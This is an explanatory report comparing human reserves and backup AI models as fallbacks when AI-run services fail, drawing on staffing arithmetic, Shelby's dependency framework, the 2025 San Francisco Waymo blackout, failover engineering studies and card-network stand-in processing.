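# Human reserves and backup AI models as the backstop when AI-run services fail

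## What are the two proposed backstops for a service run by AI?

An AI-scaled service relies on AI to handle a normal volume of work that its staff could not handle alone. Its backstop is whatever keeps it running, fully or partly, when its main AI system is unusable. People who plan for AI failure propose two main kinds. A degraded AI fallback is a smaller model, another provider's model or a rules program that takes over with lower quality or narrower scope. A human reserve is a group of people the operator keeps available, trained and equipped to do the work without the AI.

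Large banks already handle volumes of about this size. Bank of America's virtual assistant, Erica, handles more than 58 million customer interactions a month, according to Galletti and Goldman's *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly?*, and HSBC uses AI to analyse hundreds of millions of transactions a month for signs of financial crime. Firms have been slower to let AI act alone. Among 196 British financial firms surveyed, 2% had deployed AI agents with broad autonomy, according to *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

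A hypothetical service receives 200,000 cases a day, and its AI spends about 5,000 tokens (fragments of text, each a short word or part of one) on each case, or a billion tokens a day. A trained person working without the AI needs 12 minutes per case, so one day's cases would take 40,000 hours, or eight hours of uninterrupted work for each of 5,000 people. Few operators could afford to keep that many people on standby in case the AI fails. A team of 500 could clear 20,000 cases in a shift, a tenth of the daily intake. If the operator guaranteed that its staff could always handle that tenth, that would be the service's minimum human capacity.

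Whether a tenth is enough depends on the service's impact tolerance, the longest or largest disruption its operator has decided is bearable. The term comes from British financial regulation, which requires firms to set such a limit for each important service. For the invented service, the limit might be that urgent cases wait no more than two days and all others no more than two weeks. The 500 people can keep up with the urgent cases if one case in twenty is urgent, but they fall behind on the first day if one in three is.

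### Four ways to lose the AI

An outage is the easiest loss to recognise because the system stops answering or returns errors, and it usually comes back. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reported disruptions that began within an hour and a half of one another, and each fixed its own within two to three hours, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. In two and a half hours, the invented service would collect about 21,000 cases if they arrived evenly through the day. A human reserve that took half a day to assemble would arrive after the AI was working again. A second model suits a short outage much better because switching to it, which is called failover, can take minutes. But an operator that used Anthropic and kept OpenAI in reserve would have found both impaired that morning. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when one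 event disables two systems that are meant to back each other up.

Withdrawal is different because the model still works, but its provider or a government has decided to make it unavailable, and waiting does not bring it back. RiskTemplate's *AI Operational Resilience* (2026), a vendor's page and so weak evidence, gives the example of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, with closing dates of 26 April 2026 for the app and 24 September for the interface that other companies' software used. Months of notice give customers time to move to another provider, but an order that took effect overnight would not, and if it covered several providers it could also remove the backup. People could run a reduced service during the move, but probably not permanently.

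In a silent failure, the system keeps answering on time but its answers are wrong. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, describes a credit model whose applicants gradually change as the lender enters a new market. The model scores every application promptly and every availability measure looks normal, but its decisions fit the new applicants less and less well. On the invented service, a rise of two percentage points in the error rate would mean 4,000 more wrong decisions a day. Neither backstop helps while the failure goes unnoticed, because nobody has a reason to use it. A second model might also share the fault, because different systems can make correlated errors, which means they are wrong on the same cases more often than chance would produce.

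A backstop can take over only after a person or a monitor notices the failure. Jaywing, a risk consultancy, recommends an automatic circuit breaker that hands the work to a challenger model when performance leaves set limits. The breaker catches only the errors those limits measure. Galletti and Goldman describe the other way a silent failure comes to light, in which risk and compliance staff begin to doubt a system that is still running and suspend it. The system then stays suspended until they trust it again, which may take much longer than restarting it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *How AI is reshaping enterprise resiliency* recommends separate recovery targets for restoring the service and for restoring confidence in its outputs.

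The last kind of loss is compromise, in which an attacker gains control of the AI or the systems around it. In the speech *Agents of change* (2026), Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, asked whether key financial firms should have completely separate failover, or the ability to rebuild core systems quickly from "bare metal". Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns banks to prepare for AI-enabled cyber breaches* (October 2026) described bare metal systems as entirely independent of a bank's main technology. The Bank of England also plans to include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 operational resilience stress test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). Breeden was talking about core banking systems, but the difficulty is the same for an AI backup. If the second model runs under the same accounts and reads the same database as the first, an attacker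 who controls those accounts and that database also controls the backup. A human reserve has a version of this problem, because its members need case records that the attacker has not altered.

So an operator can prepare well for a two-hour outage and still have nothing that works against a break-in.

### The case for another machine

Nobody seems to have set out the whole argument for backup AI models in one place, though several people have made parts of it. The argument starts with the volume of work staff would face if the AI failed. Galletti and Goldman, both of MIT, doubt that the manual procedures in banks' continuity plans could run at scale with the staff and skills available today. They point out that AI often filters, scores and ranks activity before any employee sees it. Without that filter, staff face their usual work plus everything the AI used to remove. Banks have also cut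 back their older manual and rules-based processes as they reorganised around the AI.

Breeden said that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions is "unlikely to be ...". Members of an industry group made a similar point in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), noting that keeping a human in the loop may become strained as firms adopt AI agents. Both remarks concern supervision of AI that works, so they support the argument only indirectly. Still, checking a decision normally takes less time than making it, so an operator without enough people to check 200,000 decisions a day also lacks enough people to make them.

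If people cannot absorb the work, the other proposed backstop is a different AI model. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro after the September outages that enterprises should use multiple models and have fallback workflows and continuity plans. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warns that reliance on a few providers could create systemic risk, especially where firms cannot switch quickly to alternatives. The natural remedy is to make it possible for firms to switch quickly.

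The strongest argument for a backup model is that it could serve more customers. In the invented example, a reserve of 500 people would leave nine out of ten customers without an answer on the day the service fails, while a second model of slightly lower quality might answer nearly all of them. If so, an operator with a fixed budget would do more good by improving the second model than by paying people to stand by.

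### The case for people

The opposing argument has a clearer advocate in EthicAI, a British assurance firm. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* responds to a consultation, open until 22 July, by the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2026), an international body that monitors the financial system. EthicAI reads the draft guidance as assuming that a firm leaving an AI supplier can return to manual work, without asking whether the people who could do that work are still there. In its view, changing suppliers does not solve this problem, because the firm can still depend on AI for the workflow itself.

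The Cloud Security Alliance warns that systems that appear to use separate suppliers may depend on the same model, cloud or orchestration layer (the software that passes work between models and tools). *Claude outage, June 2026* (2026), a commentary by the consultancy Thoughtworks on a disruption at Anthropic, calls automatic switching between language models worth considering but potentially problematic. It more firmly recommends falling back on something simpler, such as keyword search when an AI search fails.

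A backup should be judged by how it performs while the main system is down. Suppose, with invented figures, that a second model could carry 90% of the volume but fails in half of the events that stop the main one. It carries 45% on average across those events, far more than a human reserve that always carries 10%, but in half of them it carries nothing. The case for a human reserve therefore depends on how much harm a complete outage does. It is strong where some customers cannot wait, such as those with a blocked payment for rent or medicine, and weak where customers lose little by waiting a day.

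It also depends on the human reserve being independent, which EthicAI itself gives reason to doubt. Institutions use the same providers and assistants and redesign their work in similar ways, so their staff may lose the ability to work unaided at about the same time. This is skill decay, the loss of a trained ability through lack of use, across a whole sector. EthicAI proposes periodic "AI-off" drills for critical work, registers of what depends on AI, and checks that staff have kept the capability, but it does not ask for a guaranteed share of normal volume. EthicAI sells assurance, so it has an interest in more checking, although it says that firms could carry out its recommendations through their own internal audit.

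An operator can use both backstops, and Dai's advice already combines models with other workflows. The dispute is about which one an operator should rely on when it lacks the resources to do both well.

### When does a fallback count?

Jonathan Shelby, a computer scientist at Oxford, published a framework in July 2026 that would force an operator to say, for each AI system it relies on, whether the service would survive without it. His starting point is that regulators ask whether an AI system is fair, safe and accurate, but don't ask this.

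He sorts dependencies into three classes. A dependency is substitutable if the firm could switch to another model or provider with acceptable effort and delay. It is degradable if the firm can fall back on something lesser, perhaps manual work or a rules engine, and still keep the service within its impact tolerance. It is irreducible if there is no workable fallback, so the service fails when the AI fails.

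Combining these classes with how critical the AI is to the service gives four tiers. Tier 1 dependencies are critical and irreducible, and Shelby wants boards to know about them and engineers to work on moving them out of this tier. Tier 2 dependencies are critical but have a fallback, which the firm must rehearse. Tier 3 dependencies are irreducible but of low importance, and the danger is that they gradually spread into critical work. Tier 4 dependencies need only ordinary monitoring, because the AI matters little and the firm could replace it.

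Shelby counts a human fallback only if the firm staffs it, the staff can still do the work without the AI, and they practise often enough to stay able. In his words, "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control." If a firm has let its manual process deteriorate, he treats the dependency as irreducible, however the firm classifies it in its own register. There is some reason to think many firms would not meet his condition. In the survey that Lewis Silkin summarise, firms rated many of their cloud relationships as both highly critical and difficult to replace, yet only a minority had tested their exit plans.

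He would also widen the impact tolerance to cover correctness as well as downtime. The firm would decide in advance how inaccurate a model can become before it counts as failed, and would monitor its accuracy, for instance by giving it test cases with known answers. A silent failure would then trigger the fallback, as an outage does.

In one of Shelby's worked examples, a firm uses a customer-service assistant built on a language model. The assistant is critical, but the firm's staffed contact centre can still handle the volume, so the dependency is degradable and belongs in Tier 2. Shelby worries that the firm will be tempted to shrink the contact centre until it can no longer take the load, which would move the dependency towards Tier 1 without anyone deciding to.

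The invented service is already where that firm might end up, since by definition its staff cannot handle the normal volume. A human reserve could still place it in Tier 2, but only if its impact tolerance, which the operator sets, allows it to run for a while at a tenth of normal volume. A tested second model would place it in the same tier. Shelby's scheme can therefore expose a backstop that exists only on paper, but it does not rank a real human reserve against a real backup model.

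In another of Shelby's examples, a firm has replaced the rules engine that monitored its payments with a machine-learning model. If it has also scrapped the old engine and has no other way to monitor payments without AI, the dependency is irreducible and belongs in Tier 1. Shelby suggests assurance from the provider, monitoring for gradual decline, exit planning and possibly a set of fallback rules that the firm keeps up to date. Those rules would be an automated backstop with no language model, so the choice is not simply between people and AI. They would probably catch less than the model, but they would keep working if the model's provider went down.

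The framework is still a proposal. Shelby calls his examples stylised, reports no trial at a real firm, and accepts that the boundaries between tiers need calibrating. He also concedes that decline is considerably harder to monitor when the model belongs to an outside provider, which may change the version without notice. An operator might then set a limit on errors but have no reliable way to tell when the model exceeded it.

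### Four tests for a backstop

Any backstop for the invented service, human or machine, has to pass four tests. The first is how many of the 200,000 daily cases it can complete, and at what quality, before the impact tolerance runs out. The second is independence, meaning whether the event that removes the main AI also removes the backstop or leaves it running with the same mistakes. The third is how soon the backstop can start and whether anyone has seen it work, for example by running the service for 72 hours with the AI switched off. The fourth is the cost of keeping it idle and of using it, and the result of this test depends partly on whether the law requires the operator to have a backstop.

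## How much of an AI-scaled workload could people take over?

The estimate of 5,000 people for the invented service was based on eight hours of uninterrupted work from each of them. A more realistic allowance is 6.5 productive hours, because people take breaks, attend briefings and hand over cases at the end of a shift. A day's 200,000 cases take 40,000 hours of work, so the service would need about 6,150 people on shift. It runs seven days a week and each person works five, so the payroll would have to be 7/5 as large, and adding 15% to cover leave and sickness brings it to about 9,900. Keeping a reserve of that size would take as many paid staff as running the service without AI.

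A guaranteed minimum is a much smaller commitment. If the operator promised that people could always handle 5% of normal volume, the human reserve would need to handle 10,000 cases a day, or 2,000 hours of work. That takes about 308 people on shift, which means employing about 495. Each further percentage point adds about 62 people to the shift and 99 to the payroll, and the operator pays them whether or not the AI ever fails. The team of 500 described earlier could clear 10% of the intake by working eight solid hours, but would clear about 8% at the more realistic pace.

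### When cases take longer than planned

All of these numbers depend on the 12 minutes per case, which is the figure an operator is most likely to get wrong. The table shows how staffing changes with the time per case.

| Minutes per case | On shift for all cases | On shift for 5% | Employed for 5% | Share of volume that 308 people on shift can clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3,080 | 154 | 248 | 10% |
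| 12 | 6,150 | 308 | 495 | 5% |
| 18 | 9,230 | 462 | 743 | 3.3% |
| 24 | 12,310 | 615 | 991 | 2.5% |

Six minutes might be realistic if staff dropped optional checks and wrote shorter replies. Eighteen or 24 is realistic if the operator timed its staff while they had a working search tool, automatic summaries of each customer's history and drafted letters, and those tools then failed with the AI. How likely the tools are to fail with the AI depends on what the reserve shares with it. The last column matters most during a failure, because the operator cannot hire anyone then. If each case takes twice as long as expected, the 308 people it planned for will clear half the cases it promised.

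Cases also arrive unevenly, which makes staffing harder. Ten thousand cases a day is about 417 an hour, or 83 hours of work. Three shifts of 103 people, each working 6.5 hours out of eight, can handle almost exactly that much. If urgent cases arrive at twice the average rate between nine and ten in the morning, about 417 of them are still waiting at ten, and the team catches up only when arrivals fall below average. A fifth more staff would give some spare capacity and raise the payroll from 495 people to about 595. An event that stops the AI may also cause a rush of cases, so the normal daily pattern is a poor guide to how much spare capacity is enough.

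### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, faced such a rush on Saturday 20 December 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross, but a car sometimes also requests confirmation from a remote agent that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company also acknowledged that requests for confirmation spiked, which created a backlog and delayed the answers.

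The fullest account is the timeline in Waymo's (2026) filing of 30 January to California's Public Utilities Commission. The first signals failed at about noon, and the cars handled them without notable trouble for about five hours. Waymo began returning cars to their depots at about 3 pm because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests to agents rose well above their usual level, agents took longer to answer, and some cars waited at dark intersections for a reply. At about 5.55 pm, Waymo suspended its ride service and stepped up its efforts to park cars or call them back. It resumed service the next day, except in areas still without power.

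Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. At a hearing three weeks earlier, Waymo had refused to give the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The count includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and by other drivers, and one car could stop several times, so SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, is wrong to describe it as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of the stops. People had to retrieve it in the remaining cases, of which SFCTA counted at least 63.

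A small share of failures still did harm. SFCTA reported that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. The Voice of San Francisco reported that the city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the city that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed its responses to hotline calls, so routine requests helped delay urgent ones.

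The mobile network may have made matters worse. According to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*, the cars lost contact with their base when 5G service failed. Waymo's filing attributed the delays to the volume of requests and did not mention the network, although a company spokesman had said two days after the blackout that the outage's effect on local connectivity contributed. A complete loss of contact cannot fully explain the delays, because requests that never reached the agents could not have created a backlog for them. Patchy coverage that slowed each exchange would fit both accounts.

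Much of the harm came from where the cars waited. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, has a safety requirement for requests that go unanswered. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating remote assistance, that the truck should then carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars can also pull over if they lose their connection, but some of those waiting for an answer that evening stayed where they were. The invented service must similarly choose what happens to each case in its queue. It could keep a suspicious payment blocked until a person looks at it, or let small payments through provisionally and review them later. If the default does less harm, fewer cases are urgent and the human reserve can be smaller.

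### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

Two months after the blackout, Waymo disclosed in *Advice, not control* (2026) that it has about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The agents answer questions from the cars and do not drive them. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February 2026 it had never used the tool outside training.

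Waymo has 70 people for 3,000 cars, or a little over two per 100 cars, but they are not a human reserve because none of them could take over a journey. If the driving software failed across the fleet, they could take calls and arrange towing, but nobody could carry the passengers, so Waymo's minimum human capacity would be zero. Many AI-scaled services probably have a similar team to handle the exceptions that the AI refers to it. An operator should count such a team as a reserve only if its members can also do the ordinary work from start to finish and would be free to do it during a failure.

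When the electricity supply failed on 20 December, Waymo's driving software kept working, but there were too few people to respond to its requests. The blackout is therefore good evidence of how a small human team copes with a sudden rush of requests from a large automated system, but it doesn't show how well people would do the AI's work if the AI failed.

The ratio of agents to cars is hard to interpret, even as evidence about the rush, without knowing how often the cars ask for help. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that all seven companies it questioned refused to disclose this. McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, told the senator only that an answer takes seconds on average, that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent replies, and that Waymo sets its staffing by city and time of day.

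A rough calculation suggests that a simple shortage of people may not explain the backlog. If all 7,000 crossings had needed a check, and each check had taken an agent 30 seconds, the work would have come to about 58 hours, which 70 agents could finish in 50 minutes. The 30 seconds is a guess, the 7,000 leaves out crossings that went wrong, and the agents had other cities to serve, so the true load could have been several times higher. But the cars made those crossings over many hours. It seems more likely that the requests came in bunches, or that the system for assigning them worked badly under pressure.

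Smith raised the second possibility in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, and labelled it speculation. He had seen companies across the industry with inadequate systems for sorting, queuing and reassigning requests when there are more than staff can handle. A poor system can make delays much longer than the staff shortage alone would. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so agents might have needed to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each request separately. If Smith is right, an operator that added agents without changing the queuing system would have gained less than it expected.

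### Did Waymo add software or staff?

The changes Waymo has described are mostly software. It told the Commission that it now has internal alerts for a sudden rise in requests about dead signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they ask for help less often. At a city hearing on 2 March, it also described more training for the people who answer the emergency hotline and a system for prioritizing operational problems, according to SFCTA. Its representatives declined to say when it would increase its operational capacity. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing, said Waymo needed more staff and a way to expand its workforce greatly in an emergency. He referred to the company's commitments to hire, but the hearing produced no number or date for them.

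There is a reasonable case for Waymo's approach. The company introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and if the cars cross dark intersections safely without them, the checks take time and add little. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, went further and told CBS News that less human interference would make the cars safer. Better software also handles a rush immediately, while extra agents have to log on first. But marking a region as blacked out reduces the work for people by relying more on the driving software, so it can't help when that software has failed.

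Waymo also still needed people on the ground. After a fireworks display on 4 July 2026, its cars jammed the roads of San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of battery. In Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I’m home*, the company partly blamed unplanned road closures and credited its roadside team with clearing the cars.

The robotaxi firm Zoox limits the work instead. Its general counsel, Nalevanko, told Markey that Zoox watches how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, brings in more of them, moves requests to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. Taking cars off the road keeps demand within what the staff can handle, and customers who can't get a robotaxi can usually travel some other way. The invented service could limit some of its cases this way, for example by closing applications for new accounts during a failure, but not the cases of people whose payments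 are already blocked.

*Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) cites a report by the news site Semafor that Waymo has roughly 4,000 cars and wants 20,000 by the end of 2027. At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 agents on duty. McNamara expects to need fewer, because the cars request help less often per mile as the software improves, and Waymo will adjust its staffing to match. Staffing to that falling average is sensible for ordinary days, but it leaves fewer spare agents when thousands of cars meet the same unfamiliar problem at once.

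### Does the argument from scale defeat a guaranteed minimum?

For the invented service, the arithmetic supports Galletti and Goldman's doubt that manual procedures could run at scale. Full reversion would take at least 3,000 people on shift at any plausible handling time in the table, and more than 12,000 at longer ones. A continuity plan that reads "revert to manual processing" doesn't cover most of the operator's customers.

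By the same arithmetic, people could still provide a guaranteed minimum service for the most urgent cases. If one case in twenty is urgent, the operator would need about 495 employees, and many banks, insurers and public agencies have large departments of that size. If one in three is urgent, it would need about 3,300 employees, with about 2,050 on shift, and the argument that the workload is too large for people would apply almost as strongly as before.

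It also depends on whether the reserve can find the urgent cases. If the AI normally ranks the queue, its failure leaves 200,000 unsorted cases a day. If staff could judge each one from the case file alone in 30 seconds, sorting would take 1,667 hours a day, the work of another 256 people on shift. Sorting alone would nearly double the size of the reserve. Customers could instead mark their own cases as urgent on a form. People tend to think their own case is urgent, so suppose a fifth of them did this. Staff would then have 40,000 cases to check and would need about 51 extra people on shift. A few fixed rules, such as putting every blocked payment to a pharmacy or landlord at the front, might cut that further. A human reserve therefore works much better with some simple automation that does not depend on the AI.

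The operator also has to keep the reserve's time for urgent work. Waymo's hotline callers waited behind a surge of requests from its cars, and urgent callers could similarly wait behind ordinary customers if both reached the 308 through the same telephone line. A separate queue with its own staff would protect the urgent cases, but some of those staff would be idle while ordinary customers waited.

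Cases that can wait at first may soon become urgent. For example, an unpaid insurance claim may become an emergency within days if the claimant's rent is due. If 1% of the waiting cases become urgent each day, about 1,900 of the 190,000 cases that the reserve leaves untouched on the first day will become urgent on the second. By the sixth day, more than 9,000 waiting cases will become urgent in a day, on top of the 10,000 new urgent cases that arrive, and the team will face almost twice the work it was built for. The right size for a reserve therefore depends on how long the failure might last as well as on how many cases are urgent when it starts.

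People could not clear the backlog afterwards either. Three days without the AI would leave 570,000 cases, or 114,000 hours of human work. The 308 people on shift would need 57 days to clear them if they did nothing else. If the AI came back with the capacity to process a fifth more than the normal intake, it would clear them in about two weeks. The human reserve can protect the customers who would suffer most from waiting, but everyone else would have to wait until the AI or a backup model was working.

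That is acceptable for an outage of hours or a few days under the limits suggested earlier, which allowed two days for urgent cases and two weeks for the rest. But if the AI system were withdrawn with no return date, the oldest ordinary cases would pass their limit after two weeks, and another 190,000 would follow every day. By then the operator would have to turn most new cases away or have a different AI system ready to take them.

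## What can a smaller or independent model keep running?

A human reserve can take only the most urgent cases, so most of the invented service's customers depend on another automated system taking over. How well they are served depends on the quality of that backup and on the switch to it, which can fail even when the backup works.

### Detecting the fault and stopping the calls

Failover starts when a monitor detects that the main system has failed. Monitors miss many crashes and error messages, even though these should be easy to spot. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) examined 156 serious incidents between April and June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs AI models for customers. Automatic monitoring caught 115 of them (74%) before a customer complained. About three-quarters of the incidents produced general server errors, which Ranganathan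 and colleagues took as a sign that the platform had kept sending requests to models that could not answer them.

The operator has to decide how many errors justify a switch. The invented service receives about 139 cases a minute. If it switches when half the cases in one minute fail, about 70 customers will see an error before the switch. Switching after five failures would be quicker, but a brief fault would then needlessly send everyone to a weaker model. In 75 of the Microsoft incidents, engineers only watched or did nothing, often because the fault cleared by itself, so waiting a minute or two is sensible. But a quarter of the incidents in April took more than about 32 hours to bring under control, although many of these may have been partial faults.

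The next step is to stop calling the failed system. A circuit breaker does this by blocking calls for a set time and then letting a few test requests through. Without one, every case waits for the main system to time out before it goes to the backup. With a 30-second time limit, about 70 of the invented service's customers would be waiting on the failed system at any moment.

The main system may also have done the work even if its reply never arrived. On the Microsoft platform, some long requests timed out for the customer, but the model later completed them. If the invented service's AI released a payment just before its reply went missing, a backup that restarted the case would pay twice. The operator can prevent this by giving each payment a unique number and having the payment system reject any number it has already processed.

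### Which backup should take over?

The right backup depends on what has failed. Of the 156 Microsoft incidents, 150 affected a single endpoint, the address at which other software reaches a particular model. Another model from the same provider, or the same model in another region, would probably have been available in most of them. Yet rerouting was the first effective remedy in only seven. That count reflects only what the engineers did, and rerouting might have worked more often if they had tried it. All the incidents occurred on one provider's platform, so they offer little evidence about moving work to a different company.

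| Backup | Work it could take | What the operator must keep ready | What could still stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model from the same provider | Nearly all cases, with more mistakes on hard ones | Tested instructions and a sufficient usage allowance | A provider-wide outage or withdrawal |
| Another provider's model | Nearly all cases, perhaps at similar quality | A second contract, separately tested instructions and a sufficient usage allowance | An event that affects both providers |
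| Open-weight model on the operator's own machines | Many cases, depending on the task | Servers and people who can run them | A power, network or hardware failure at the operator's site |
| Rules program | Only the cases its authors foresaw | Up-to-date rules and the records they use | Unfamiliar cases or missing records |

A smaller model from the same provider is the easiest to switch to because it usually works with the same accounts and software. Another provider's model takes more preparation, since instructions refined for one model may work less well on another. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so an operator that keeps its own copy can go on using the model if the developer stops offering it, unless the law or the licence forbids that. A rules program might release any blocked payment under £50 to a landlord whom the customer has paid before, and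 leave everything else in the queue.

Open-weight models usually score below the leading closed models on general tests, but an operator can't tell from the gap how much worse its own service would be with one. A general score averages many kinds of task, often including advanced mathematics and programming. A model that is weak at those may still read an insurance claim as well as the leading model does. Another may score close to the leading model overall but misapply the operator's refund policy or misread letters in Welsh.

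The operator therefore has to test each candidate on past cases from the service. If a model gets about 3% of cases wrong, a test on 1,000 cases with known answers would measure that rate to within about one percentage point. One point is 2,000 decisions a day at the invented service, so the operator might prefer 10,000 cases, which would narrow the margin to about a third of a point. The operator should also check the results for each type of case separately, because it can restrict the backup to the types it handles well.

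Any cases the backup doesn't handle have to go to people or wait. If the human reserve can manage 5% of normal volume, the backup must finish the other 95% without help. In a service with 200,000 cases a day, a backup that finished 85% would send 30,000 to a team that can handle 10,000, and some of the customers left waiting might well have urgent cases.

### Carrying over unfinished work

A model that takes over partway through a case needs a record of what has already happened. In a typical chat service, the operator's software sends the model the whole conversation with each new message. If the software sends the backup only the latest message, the backup may write a fluent reply that fails to account for anything the customer said earlier.

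In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) measured how much a backup model's recall depends on receiving the earlier conversation. They created 150 artificial conversations in which the user mentioned a fact, such as a preference for Thai food, talked about unrelated subjects and finally asked the model to recall the fact. At that last question, their software simulated a failure of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and switched to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They ran the set five times, making 750 failovers. When Claude received the full conversation, it recalled the fact in 744 of them and left out a detail, such as the day in a date, in the other six. When it received only the last question, it never recalled the fact.

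The result of zero was inevitable, because nobody could have answered those questions without the earlier messages. Pandey and Singh describe dropping the history as standard industry practice. They work for Metriqual, which has its own software for routing requests between AI providers. But they also write that LiteLLM, a widely used routing program, forwards the same request when a provider fails, and in the format they describe, that request already contains the whole conversation. Some existing products may therefore do about as well as theirs.

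The 744 successes are good evidence that one model can continue another's conversation, but the models were older and had to recall only one fact. A model taking over an insurance claim would need to know much more, including which documents the first AI has checked, what it has promised the customer and which payments it has started. The operator should keep this information in a record outside the model, where a different model or a member of the human reserve can read it.

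*Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes how a handover can corrupt a conversation. An early version of their system kept the context almost every time with five conversations running at once, but only about 28% of the time with 100, because the backup received fragments of other conversations. The software stored all the histories together, so while one conversation waited for a model's reply, another could overwrite its history. Every request still returned HTTP 200, the standard web code for success. Giving each conversation its own copy of the history solved the problem.

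This would be worse than an outage for a service that handles money or medical details, because one customer could receive another's information. The fault was in the pair's own test software, so the 28% doesn't measure how often commercial products fail, but it shows why a small trial is not enough. If the invented service's AI spent 45 seconds on each case, about 100 cases would be in progress at any time, as many as in the test that went wrong.

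*Failure Atlas* also describes a bug in how LiteLLM passed on answers from Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machines. When the model called several tools at once, LiteLLM gave every call the same number, and the receiving software joined them into one unreadable string. The error appeared only at the next turn of the conversation, where it looked like a network problem. LiteLLM's developers have since fixed the bug. An operator could encounter this kind of fault when switching from a commercial provider to an open-weight model, even if both models worked perfectly.

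Pandey and Singh conclude that silent failures are the most serious kind in this software. Their catalogue has only five entries, two of them silent, and their employer would benefit if customers worried more about the problem. The mechanisms they explain are still plausible, and an operator can test for them with little effort by sending cases with known answers through the whole failover at full volume and checking the results.

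### Stand-in processing in card payments

Card networks have long used an automated backup that makes real decisions. When someone pays by card, the network sends the payment to the bank that issued the card for approval. If the bank's system is down, the network approves or declines the payment on the bank's behalf, which is called stand-in processing. According to the Nilson Report's *Visa Adds Artificial Intelligence to Stand-In Processing*, Visa's service is as old as its network, covers every bank on the network and takes over within milliseconds.

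Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (10 June 2025) require banks that issue Mastercard cards to use stand-in processing. When a bank doesn't answer in time, its payments go to stand-in processing or to another backup that the bank has named. Stand-in processing has daily limits, which a bank may set above Mastercard's default but not below it. The bank is liable for every payment approved this way, so it has a reason not to set the limits too high. The invented service could similarly let its backup release up to £200 per customer per day and forbid it to close accounts.

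These restrictions turn away many good customers. Visa's *Smarter STIP*, an undated paper about one of the company's own products, reports that banks approve 93% of payments when their systems are working, but stand-in processing under fixed rules approves only 67%. Visa attributes the gap to banks' cautious rules, which treat all cards with the same opening digits alike, whatever their history. It counts 101 million transactions a year during outages. If the 26-percentage-point gap applied to all of them, stand-in processing would refuse about 26 million payments a year that the banks would have approved.

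In some outages the results were much worse. On 15 February 2019, a Canadian payment processor was down for eight hours, and stand-in processing declined all 600,000 of its transactions. A month earlier, during a three-hour outage at a large Latin American bank, stand-in processing approved 49% of transactions and declined 200,000. The Canadian backup responded to every request but was useless to customers, so an operator that measured only whether its backup was responding would have counted those eight hours as a success.

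In October 2020, Visa introduced a machine-learning model that uses each card's history to predict what the bank would have decided. Visa reports that the model agrees with the banks more than 95% of the time. This is weak evidence that the model works well, because banks approve 93% of payments, so a program that approved everything would agree with them 93% of the time. Results from a real outage at a European bank are better evidence. The approval rate rose by more than 30% for remote payments and by 20% for in-person payments, though Visa does not report how many of the extra approvals the bank would have refused.

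The operator of the invented service could similarly train a small model on the main AI's past decisions. The small model would probably be cheap to run, but it would also learn the main AI's mistakes. Its task would also be harder than that of Visa's model, which only approves or declines payments.

### Sha's Simplex design

Stand-in processing takes over when a bank doesn't answer. Engineers have also had to guard against wrong answers from complex systems. In 2001, Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, published a design for this called Simplex. *Architectural Reference Models For Safety-Critical Systems* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes it as a switch between a high-assurance controller and a high-performance one.

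*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two programs that sort a list, a slow one that engineers have proved works and a fast one that is unproven. The fast program runs first, and the system lets it rearrange the items but not add, remove or change any. A checker then makes one pass through the list to see whether it is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. For 10,000 items, the check takes about 10,000 comparisons, while a simple sorting method can need about 50 million. The system can therefore use the fast program nearly all the time and still guarantee a correct result.

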